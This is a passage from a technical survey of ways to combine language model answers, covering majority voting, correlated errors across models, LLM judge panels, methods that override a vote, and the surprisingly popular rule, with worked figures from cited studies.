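A new prompt can help when the old wording caused the error, as in Jo's car-wash test. Superficial changes, such as Wang and colleagues' reordering of the worked examples, help much less.

Shuffling the options exposes position effects like those in Ding's test, but not the wrong answers that gpt-4o kept repeating in Bradley's test. Shuffling is still needed when several models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models choose the better of two responses, and all nine tended to prefer the one labelled A, although the prompt warned them against doing so.

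Solving a problem by a second method can reveal a faulty step in the first. For example, one way to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3 is to add the 50 multiples of 2 to the 33 multiples of 3 and subtract the 16 that are multiples of both, which gives 67. A reasoning chain that omits the subtraction gets 83. Another method avoids that step by subtracting the 33 numbers divisible by neither from 100. But if the model takes "or" to exclude numbers divisible by both, either method gives 51, so comparing their answers would not reveal the misreading.

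Sampling alone may not produce a second method of solving the problem, since Saha and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left models with fewer distinct ways to continue a solution. An evaluator may have to ask for a different method in the prompt.

### Another language

Asking the same problem in another language changes all of its wording. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) tested this with Gemma2-9B on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in 11 languages. Voting over one sample in each language gave the right answer 90.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for ten samples in English, a difference of seven problems. Ten samples in every language, 110 in all, reached 91.6%. Adding certain languages lowered the accuracy.

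Other results are mixed. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), a vote across languages on GSM8K beat ordinary self-consistency for Qwen2.5 with at least 16 solutions, but fell slightly short of it for Llama 3.1. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) compared votes over languages, paraphrases and plain repeats, using Qwen2.5-72B on GPQA. The multilingual vote matched or beat the others only with the best combination of languages, which a developer would need an answer key to find. It did worse with a random combination.

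A model usually reasons less accurately in languages that are rare in its training text. Votes cast in those languages may be wrong in different ways from the English votes, but they are also wrong more often. Combining votes from different models involves the same trade-off.

### Successive readings of one chain

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. To save compute, some systems prompt it for an answer early. The software adds a phrase such as "Final Answer:" to the unfinished reasoning, records what the model writes next, and repeats this at later points in the reasoning. If several answers in a row agree, the software stops the model and returns that answer.

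Answers read at successive points in one chain of reasoning all depend on the same earlier text, so their agreement shows only that the chain hasn't changed its answer. If the chain miscopied a number in its second line, the mistake affects every later reading, whereas ten separate samples would each have to miscopy the number to share the mistake.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested such agreement as a signal to stop reasoning. They generated each chain in full and applied the stopping rules afterwards, so the readings couldn't affect the reasoning. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model produced 1,500 chains on MATH-500. In 1,477 of them, three readings in a row agreed at some point without a hedging word such as "wait". The first answer to pass this test was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished chains. On one problem, the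 model gave 37 in ten successive readings and then finished with the correct answer, 46.

Answers requested early in a chain also depend on the wording of the prompt. Mo and colleagues used two differently worded prompts to request an answer from the same unfinished text. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Many early answers therefore seem to be placeholders that the model produces because it is prompted for one.

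Requiring 12 matching readings still saved 32% of the tokens, but 216 stops returned an answer that the chain would later have changed. The change would have been from wrong to right in 155 of these cases, from right to wrong in 16, and from one wrong answer to another in 45.

The researchers then tried 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met any of the three targets set in advance. The loosest target allowed a loss of 3.5 points of accuracy for a saving of at least 30%. A rule based on the model's confidence in a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning met all three. Its most cautious setting lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28.2%. Stopping early can therefore work, but agreement alone was a poor signal for when to stop.

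The size of the failure depends partly on the scoring. The targets gave equal weight to each benchmark, including one with only six problems in the selection set. When all problems were pooled, the best safe rule fell just short of its target. The experiment covered only competition mathematics.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Different models have separate weights and often separate developers, so they might seem to be the best source of independent votes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on the multiple-choice answers behind two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

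| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option, % | Expected from random choice, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (four options) | 71 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| HuggingFace (mostly ten options) | 349 | 42.3 | 12.7 |

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. But models from different companies are not necessarily different. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

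More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. In the regression for Helm, when two average models from different developers are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the rate is about 74%.

The study doesn't establish why better models agree more often when they are wrong. Similar training data is one possible cause, but a simpler one is that models stop making scattered errors first as they improve. Suppose two weak models both miss the same 350 questions. On 50 of them, both have learned the same misconception, and on the other 300 each picks at random among three wrong options. They give the same wrong answer on about 150 of the 350 questions, or 43%. Two stronger models have the same 50 misconceptions but guess on only 50 other questions. They agree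 on about 67 of 100, although they share no more misconceptions than the weak pair. Questions with a faulty answer key would have the same effect as the misconceptions.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the grading model's own mistakes were marked correct.

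### Nine judges and a law test

Kohli measured how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were checked against the majority label from 100 people. On 1,000 items from MNLI, one of the three datasets used, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine votes were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of votes, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

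The panel did no better than its best member, apart from a difference of 0.2 points that could be chance:

| Test | Vote of nine models, % correct | Best single model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Choosing one model from each family didn't help, since those seven models were worth only 1.93 independent votes. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Rewording the prompt, reversing the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes, and chain-of-thought prompting lowered it to 1.94. All nine models used the same prompt and temperature in each test, so the results show that these changes didn't make the models differ more from one another, but not whether mixing several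 prompts in one vote would help.

Agreement still predicted accuracy. All nine votes were for the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% accuracy on the rest.

Kohli estimates that independent judges would have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI, and that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the shortfall. The second estimate measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, which is a poor guide to what models find hard. The models also used "contradiction" too often, so some of their shared errors may come from interpreting the labels differently.

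*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a similar comparison on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that voting doesn't help because the models tend to fail on the same questions.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, almost ten points below the vote, which beat 11 of them. Some models scored below 0.6, and giving them the same vote as Gemini would lower the panel's accuracy even if errors were independent. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence of what the models know, since at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7%.

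### Why the overlap looks like 60% in one study and 10% in another

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of the high-agreement errors of Qwen2.5-14B, which seems to contradict these results, but the two studies measured shared errors differently. Kim and colleagues calculated their rate only over questions that both models missed. Tan and colleagues included every question on which Qwen repeated an error, even if Llama answered it correctly. They also required Llama to make the same error consistently, whereas Kim and colleagues required only one matching answer.

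Both can be true of one pair of models, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose the first model repeats a wrong answer on 100 questions. The second model is wrong on 40 of them. It gives the same wrong answer as the first on 24 of those 40, and does so in every sample on 10 of the 24. The overlap is 60% by the first method (24 of 40) and 10% by the second (10 of 100).

The questions differed too. Tan and colleagues used free-form questions, where two models can give many different wrong answers, while a four-option question has only three. Their second model was also five times the size of the first, so it could probably answer more of the questions correctly.

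The useful figure for checking an answer is how often the second model disagrees with a wrong answer, which is 76 times in 100 in this example. But if the second model is also wrong, its agreement is weak reassurance.

### Diversity measures that mostly measure skill

Developers often choose models for a panel by how much their errors differ. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined five measures of this difference on 30 models and 356 questions from MMLU-Pro. It formed every possible group of two, three or four models, 31,900 in all, and compared each group's majority vote with its best member.

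The vote beat the best member in 9.98% of the 4,060 groups of three. That comparison favors the best member, because it was chosen and scored on the same questions. When the audit chose the best member on half the questions and scored it on the other half, the vote beat it in 18.71% of groups. Yet in every group, some other member was right on questions that the best one missed.

One measure, the fraction of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, was almost a restatement of low accuracy. Its rank correlation with the average error rate was 0.991. A developer who picked the most diverse trio by this measure would mostly be picking weak models. An identity connects two of the other measures with accuracy. For any pair,

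average error rate = (both wrong) + ½ × (exactly one wrong)

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and both are wrong on 10%, then each is wrong alone on another 10%, so exactly one is wrong on 20%. At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement of this kind means fewer shared failures. If accuracy varies, more disagreement may only mean that a model is worse.

Before any adjustment for accuracy, trios with more disagreement gained less from voting (rank correlation −0.67). After Kim controlled for the best and average accuracy, the correlation became +0.29. Of the five measures, only the rate at which both models of a pair fail had a stable link to the gain from voting, with a correlation of −0.45 before the adjustment and −0.43 after it.

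The link is modest. The shared-failure rate identified winning trios with an AUROC of 0.597, which is too low to be reliable. The 356 questions were also easier than average, because the audit kept only those on which software could read all 30 answers.

### When mixing beats more samples from the best model

With enough samples, a majority vote among the best model's answers converges on its most common answer to each question. Suppose these answers are right on 80 of 100 questions. If two other models join the vote, each of the three casts its own most common answer as one vote, and the best model's answer stands when all three differ. The result then changes only when the other two models agree on a different answer from the best model's.

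Suppose that, after many samples, the best model settles on the correct answer to 80 of 100 questions, and two other models then vote alongside it. If those two agree on the correct answer for six of its 20 errors, and on the same wrong answer for three of its 80 correct ones, the three models together get 83 right. Two weaker models might correct four errors but outvote nine correct answers, which leaves 75. Adding other models works better than sampling the best model further when they correct more of the errors that persist with more samples than they overturn of its correct answers.

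Combining different models is most likely to help when they are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that a varied group of models did better than repeated samples from a single model at matched quality. Across the study's pool of 67 models, though, combining models rarely beat using the single best one.

The average correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to predict the result. Chen proves that it can't determine how often all the models fail together, and a small example with two possible answers shows that the vote can differ as well. In both trios below, each model misses two of four questions and every pair shares exactly one miss:

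| Question | Wrong models, first trio | Wrong models, second trio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, C |
| 3 | B | B, C |
| 4 | C | None |

The first trio's majority is right on three questions and the second's on only one.

A vote cannot be right when every model is wrong, so if all the models fail on a fraction β of the questions, the largest possible gain over the best model is 1 − β minus that model's accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, 15 models all failed on 3% of questions and the best was right on 85%, so the limit was 12 points. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, it was 4.4 points. Multiple-choice questions can inflate this limit, because some model may guess correctly. When Chen asked GPQA Diamond questions without the options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

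Retraining a model with a different random seed doesn't necessarily produce a voter with different strengths. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of one model this way and drew 16 responses per problem from each copy on 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as solved if a copy was right at least 10% of the time. Picking the best copy for each problem appeared to solve 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. Shuffling the results at random among the copies still gave an apparent advantage of 9.6 points, so most of it was due to chance.

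Voting among the copies brought no detectable gain, although the tests could have missed a small one. Stronger training on different data did produce copies with different strengths.

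## Correct answers that lose the vote

When a plurality vote returns a wrong answer, the correct answer may still be among the samples. If it is, a better way of choosing could find it without any new reasoning. Otherwise, getting the correct answer requires generating a new one.

### How often the correct answer is available

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, had three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) answer 150 questions from five recent mathematics contests 16 times each. On average, the majority vote was right on 78.4% of the questions. The correct answer appeared but lost the vote on 9.3%, and never appeared on 12.3%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%).

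Choosing among the samples can't raise accuracy above the share of questions with at least one correct sample. Because 12.3 questions have no correct sample, even a perfect chooser would gain only 9.3 points here.

Drawing more samples raises this ceiling without necessarily improving the vote. A correct answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and a 96% chance in 64. But it would typically get about three of the 64 votes, so it would still be hard to identify. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses also inflate the ceiling, as they do for panels of models.

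Very small models lose many correct answers in the vote. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* compares the greedy answer with a vote of five samples on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500, using full and 4-bit compressed versions of Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. Depending on the model version and benchmark, the vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, and a wrong greedy answer with a correct one on 4% to 12.5%. For the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, the losses (7%) exceeded the gains (4%), and accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%.

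In 80% to 90% of the losses, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In 42% to 67% of the losses, the correct answer was among the five samples. The researchers conclude that much of the harm comes from how votes are counted, so more samples aren't the obvious remedy. But winning with two votes out of five doesn't show that an answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.4, one wrong answer has 0.3, and the other samples never match each other. The wrong answer beats the correct one in 28% of five-sample votes but in fewer than 1% of votes with 500 samples. The experiment had only one round of sampling per model version and benchmark, so it can't show how many losses more votes would have reversed.

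### Rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang call any replacement of the vote's winner an override. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, and a regression if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Some overrides are neither, because they swap one wrong answer for another.

Suppose the vote is right on C of N questions, and a method then makes R rescues and D regressions. Of the C correct answers, C − D survive, and the rescues add R more. The change in accuracy is

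(C − D + R)/N − C/N = (R − D)/N

If the method makes O overrides in all, the same change equals

(O/N) × (R/O − D/O)

A method that sometimes overrides the majority vote changes accuracy by the product of two factors. The first is how often it overrides the vote. The second is the fraction of overrides that correct an error minus the fraction that introduce one.

One of Ma and Zhang's methods has the model write eight programs for each question, and software runs them. If at least five programs print the same answer and it differs from the majority vote, that answer replaces the vote's. Three models, 150 questions and three separate sets of 16 samples give 1,350 votes, and the method overrode about 5% of them. About 56% of the overrides corrected a wrong answer, and 13% replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The reported rates correspond to 38 corrections and 9 new errors, so accuracy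 rose by 29/1,350, or 2.15 percentage points.

An accurate majority vote is hard to improve because the questions it gets right far outnumber those where a correct answer was sampled but lost. In these experiments, the vote chose the correct answer on 78.4 of every 100 questions, and a correct answer lost on another 9.3. A method that changed one in ten of the vote's correct choices to wrong ones would lose 7.8 questions, so it would have to choose the correct answer on 84% of the 9.3 to break even. A method that ignored the vote counts would have to choose correctly on 89% of the questions with a correct sample to match the vote.

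### Starting from the vote

In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) tried many ways of correcting the vote, including having the model review its own answers, judge groups of solutions and rank solutions by its internal states. Most did worse than the plain vote. Their more successful method keeps the vote's winner unless new evidence from the same model outweighs that answer's lead in votes.

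For the two leading answers, the model writes a one-sentence interpretation of the question that would lead to each. The method then collects two more rounds of solutions. In one, the model states an interpretation of its own before solving the problem. In the other, it receives one of the existing interpretations as a hypothesis and works out the answer again. The runner-up wins if

ln[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f · ln[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g · ln[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)] > 0

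b₁ and b₂ are the original vote counts for the leader and the runner-up, and f and g are the counts from the two new rounds. The weights r_f and r_g are the fractions of each round's attempts that ended in one of the two leading answers. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

In one example, a wrong answer led the runner-up by 18 votes to 4, which gives a first term of −1.34. The new rounds favoured the runner-up by 13 to 8 and by 4 to 0, which adds 0.44 and 1.61 at full weight. The total is 0.72, so the runner-up wins. The four answers in the last round contributed most to overturning the 14-vote lead. The rule is therefore sensitive to errors that the model repeats when it reworks a problem, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge.

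Across three models and three mathematics benchmarks, with 24 original samples per question, the rule made 168 overrides, including 78 rescues and 35 regressions. The net gain was 43 correct answers in 6,267 questions, or 0.7 percentage points. The largest gain was on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, where 19 rescues and 4 regressions raised accuracy from 51.6% to 54.6%. With Qwen3-4B on the same problems, four rescues and four regressions left accuracy unchanged. The method also generates more solutions than the plain vote, although on GSM8K, increasing the ordinary samples from 24 to 56 didn't improve the vote.

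### Ranked ballots

A sample can also carry more than one answer. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), each response ranks several possible answers, and one of three election rules combines the rankings. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and nine samples rank the answers like this:

| Samples | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
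| 3 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

A plurality vote returns 15, but all three ranked methods return 12:

- Instant-runoff voting eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, which is 9, and transfers its two votes to 12. The result is 5 to 4.
- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so 12 gets 12 points, 15 gets 8 and 9 gets 7.
- Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 for a first choice, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. The totals are 6 for 12, 5.67 for 15 and 4.83 for 9.

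If 15 had been correct, the same rankings would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Ranked ballots help only if the model tends to place the correct answer second when its first choice is wrong. They can also raise the maximum possible accuracy, because an answer that no sample ranked first can win a Borda count. Sakai and colleagues describe the gains over plurality voting as modest.

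### Delegated votes

Sakai and colleagues propose a different rule, in which an uncertain group passes part of its vote to other groups, whereas confidence weighting only shrinks that vote. The rule uses the same 16 groups of eight samples that they drew from Qwen3-1.7B for each MMLU-Pro question. Each group keeps a share of its vote equal to one minus its normalised entropy, so a group whose samples agree keeps most of it. The rest goes to groups with similar written reasoning, which keep part of what they receive and pass on the remainder by the same rule, until all the votes have settled on answers.

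On one philosophy question, ten groups chose D and six chose the correct answer, I. The D groups reasoned in dissimilar ways, while the I groups' reasoning was much more alike. On average, a D group kept 28.7% of its vote and sent 53.4% of the rest to I groups, while an I group kept 32.7% and sent 48.1% of the rest to D groups. After the transfers, answer I won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

If all groups on the same side behave alike, the minority wins when

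n · (r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m

where n is the number of groups, k of them favour the majority answer A and m favour the minority answer B. For each side, r is the ratio of delegated to kept votes, and λ is the share of delegated votes that crosses to the other side. In the example, the left side is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or about 5.4, which exceeds the lead of 4. The formula predicted the winner on 96.5% of 7,688 questions without a lopsided vote.

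On all 12,032 questions, delegation corrected 366 wrong answers but replaced 185 correct ones with wrong ones, raising accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. At least one group was right on 44.7% of the questions, so no method of choosing among the groups' answers could score higher than that. In another version, each group kept more of its vote when its samples reasoned in more varied ways. This version lost only 39 correct answers but corrected only 187 wrong ones, so accuracy rose less, by about 1.2 points.

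The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of delegation, because Sakai and colleagues counted tied majority votes as wrong. Breaking an 8–8 tie correctly therefore counted as a rescue, although a random choice would have been right half the time. Delegation also fails when a model is more consistent when it is wrong than when it is right. On one engineering question, the two leading answers had seven groups each, and the wrong one won because its groups were more certain.

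### Verifiers and models that read the candidates

A trained verifier is a model that learns from solutions marked right or wrong and then scores new ones. Training one requires problems with known answers. Ma and Zhang trace the method to Karl Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 trained verifiers to rank sampled solutions. Software that returns the highest-scoring sample can pick a correct answer that only one sample reached, but it can also replace a correct majority answer with a convincing wrong one that scores higher.

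In Ma and Zhang's tests, having the original model check its own candidates raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. The model judged each of its five leading answers four times, and the vote's winner was replaced only if the model rejected it every time and accepted one alternative every time. When a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among the 8-billion-parameter model's five leading answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 on the development questions. Some of the gain on the test questions could come from the stronger model solving the problem itself.

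Other systems show a model all the candidates with their reasoning. In *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026), the same model attempted each question in four ways: an ordinary chain of reasoning, a planned solution, a debate with a critic, and a choice among eight parallel attempts. In a final call, the model read all four results and chose one. On the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro's final choice was right 49.9% of the time, versus 48.4% for the best single method. At least one of the four answers was right on 56.0% of the questions.

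On 140 of these questions, a wrong answer had more support than the correct one. Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose the correct answer on 58 of them, or 41%. The rate was 33% for Gemini 3 Flash, 30% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 22% for DeepSeek V3.2. Kankariya and Arık report Gemini 3.1 Pro's 58 correct choices as a "net accuracy gain" of 2.32%, which is 58/2,500. That figure doesn't subtract the questions on which the vote would have been right and the model chose a wrong answer, so the net gain over a plain vote could be smaller.

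Reading the candidates helped least when none of them agreed. Gemini 3 Flash gave four different answers on 208 questions, and at least one answer was correct on 20.7% of them. The final choice was correct on only 5.8% of the 208, about the same as picking one of the four at random.

A model can also write a new answer instead of choosing one. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) includes one prompt that has the model review the candidates and write a correct solution, and another that has it return the number of the best candidate. Choosing a candidate can give a correct answer only if at least one sample is correct, but writing a new answer doesn't have this limit. If one sample sets up the right equation but solves it incorrectly, and another solves a wrong equation correctly, a model could combine the correct steps into an answer that neither gave.

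*The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to combine sampled solutions into a final answer. Qwen3-1.7B solved 35% of the problems on AIME 2025, and the trained model raised this to 50% using Qwen3-1.7B's solutions. The 35% isn't the accuracy of a vote, so voting alone might have achieved part of the improvement. The gain over voting was especially large when few samples gave the most common answer. Because the trained model can write any answer, it can also replace a correct winning answer with a wrong one that appeared in no sample.

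### Running programs and asking other models

A program can correct an error that more reasoning by the same model would repeat. Ma and Zhang required each program to calculate its answer, for example by exhaustive search, and discarded programs that only printed a number. These are the results across the 1,350 votes:

| Matching programs needed, out of 8 | Votes overridden, % | Rescues per 100 votes | Regressions per 100 votes | Gain, points |
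|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.81 | 0.67 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 2.59 | 0 | 2.59 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 2.52 | 0 | 2.52 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.70 | 0 | 1.70 |

Requiring six matching programs instead of five removed every regression but few of the rescues. A stricter rule can only remove overrides, though, so fewer regressions don't by themselves show that the remaining overrides are more reliable. The overrides with eight matching programs came from only eight questions.

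Running the programs seems to matter. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, software ran a set of programs, and the model also predicted their output. Running them produced 15 overrides on five questions and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. The predictions produced no overrides.

Drawing eight more reasoning samples from the original model changed little. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the new samples repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time, and no answer reached five 60% of the time. The new samples overrode the wrong answer only 4.5% of the time, and never did when seven of them had to match.

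Samples from a more accurate model rescued many more correct answers, but using that model alone worked about as well. Letting Qwen3-30B override the 8-billion-parameter model's vote when at least five of its eight answers agreed raised accuracy by 14.0 points. A plain vote among the same eight Qwen answers, without the weaker model's 16 samples, was 0.4 points more accurate than that. The difference could be chance, so the weaker model's samples added computation without a detectable benefit.

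## The surprisingly popular rule

Most ways of recovering a correct answer that lost the vote need something new, such as a trained verifier, a program or a stronger model. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that needs only one more response from each voter. Each person gives an answer and a meta-prediction, which is a forecast of how the other voters will answer. The rule returns the answer that got more votes than the voters predicted, even if another answer got more votes overall.

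### Two questions with the same votes

Prelec and colleagues ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people say yes to both, but the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. People who say yes to Philadelphia may know only that it is a large, historic city. Those who say no probably know about Harrisburg, and they expect most people to get the question wrong.

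A model with two possible worlds, one where yes is true and one where no is true, shows how the forecasts separate the two questions. Everyone knows how people would vote in each world but not which world is the real one. Each person has some private evidence, votes for the answer it makes more likely, and uses it to forecast the vote. These are the paper's numbers, with the average forecasts worked out from them:

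| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes before any private evidence | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes votes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes votes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters, of no voters | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| Yes votes forecast by yes voters, by no voters | 86%, 71% | 50%, 25% |
| Average forecast of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

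For example, someone who votes yes on the Philadelphia question thinks there is a 2/3 chance that 20/21 of the votes are yes and a 1/3 chance that 2/3 of them are, so they forecast a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86%. The average forecast across all voters is 81%. Yes gets only 67% of the votes, so the rule returns no. On the Columbia question, yes also gets 67%, but the average forecast is 42%, so the rule returns yes.

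No method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, because the votes and confidence are the same for each. A confidence-weighted vote returns yes both times, and choosing the answer whose supporters are most confident returns no both times.

### Why the correct answer beats its forecast

The proof for two options has two steps. Let a be the correct answer and b the other one. Let V(a|a) be the share of votes for a in the world where a is true, and V(a|b) the share in the world where b is true.

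People who vote for *a* think *a* is more likely to be true than people who vote for *b* do, so a vote for *a* is evidence for *a*. By Bayes' rule, votes for *a* must then be more common when *a* is true than when *b* is, so V(a|a) is greater than V(a|b).

A person who gives a a probability of q forecasts that its share of the vote will be

q · V(a|a) + (1 − q) · V(a|b)

Each person's forecast of the vote share for the correct answer, a, is a weighted average of the actual share, V(a|a), and a smaller one, so it is too low unless the person is certain of a. The average forecast is therefore too low for the correct answer and too high by the same amount for the wrong one.

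With more than two options, voters can underestimate the votes for several answers at once. Prelec and colleagues then give each answer k the score

score(k) = v_k · Σ_i f(i|k) / f(k|i)

where v_k is the share of votes for k, and f(i|k) is the average forecast of votes for i among people who voted for k. On the Philadelphia question, no scores 1/3 × (1 + (5/7)/(1/7)) = 2, and yes scores 2/3 × (1 + (1/7)/(5/7)) = 0.8. The ratio of 2.5 is also the ratio between the probabilities that the two groups gave to the correct answer, 5/6 and 1/3. The score therefore finds the voters who would be least surprised by the truth. It can fail if supporters of a wrong answer consider the correct answer more probable than its own supporters do.

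### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that people know how others would vote in each world, but the rule can work with less precise forecasts. If everyone answering the Philadelphia question forecast the vote only for the world they thought more likely, the average forecast would be 86% and the rule would still return "no".

Forecasts of an even split do more damage. If everyone forecasts 50%, the rule is the same as majority voting. With the numbers in the table, the rule returns the wrong answer once more than 46% of the voters forecast 50%.

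Another premise is that people's private evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. If everyone in a crowd has read the same wrong book, nobody has the evidence that would correct the error. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule gives the best answer for the available evidence, which can be misleading.

The proof also assumes an infinite crowd. In the paper's simulations of ideal voters, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the rule was almost infallible with large crowds. With 30 voters and 50 questions, however, it was significantly better than majority voting in only 392 of 1,000 simulated studies. Larger majorities were right more often in these simulations. A majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time, and a majority of 55% was right only slightly more often than chance.

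The rule also needs voters to be honest, because someone could help an answer win by forecasting few votes for it. Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme, discourages this. It rewards accurate forecasts and also pays voters for their answer, based on the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's actual share of votes and the geometric mean of the shares forecast for it. In the Philadelphia example, people who voted "no" would earn 0.62 for their answer and people who voted "yes" would earn −0.19.

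### Experiments with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items. The last two columns of the table show the average forecast of yes votes (or votes for "malignant" or "expensive") by people who voted each way:

| Task | Voters | Items per group | Forecast by yes voters, % | Forecast by no voters, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | Three groups of 51, 32 and 33, mostly students | 50 | 73 | 49 |
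| General knowledge | 39 online workers | 80 | 59 | 45 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 across the panel | 79 | 34 |
| Art, worth over $30,000 or not | 20 graduate students | 90 | 46 | 22 |
| Art, worth over $30,000 or not | 20 art professionals | 90 | 53 | 14 |

In every study, people expected more votes for their own answer than people on the other side did, as the model predicts.

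Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items where voters gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could be due to chance.

The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. Every state-capital question named the state's largest city, which is the kind of misleading clue the rule is good at correcting. The average forecast was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general knowledge questions, compared with 22% in the other studies, which left the rule little room to change the result. The researchers used pilot tests to choose questions on which the majority was wrong about half the time, so the results don't show how the rule would do on an ordinary quiz.

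In the art study, the rule corrected a shared bias. People assume that most artworks are cheap, so a majority vote counts the same assumption many times. An average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Under the rule, a work needed only about 25% of the votes, rather than 50%, to be judged expensive.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) extended the rule to ranking several items. Combining votes with forecasts recovered the true order significantly better than rules that used votes alone, even when the votes and forecasts were each no better than random guesses.

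### What a language model could forecast

A developer who wants to use the rule on samples from a language model has to decide what the model should forecast.

The voters can be samples from a single AI model. Voters in the two-world model have different evidence, whereas these samples differ only in their random draws. If the AI model answers yes in seven samples out of ten and accurately forecasts 70%, neither answer is more popular than predicted. Forecasts could still help if the samples that recall Harrisburg also predict that most others won't.

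The model could instead predict how people would answer. The rule would then favour answers that the model gives more often than it predicts people would. This might correct a popular misconception, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If 90% of samples give the correct answer but the model predicts that 97% of people would, the rule returns a wrong answer.

The surprisingly popular rule can't correct an error that every sample repeats, whichever kind of forecast it uses. A unanimous answer gets 100% of the votes and no forecast can be higher, so the answer never gets fewer votes than predicted, and the rule has no other answer to choose.

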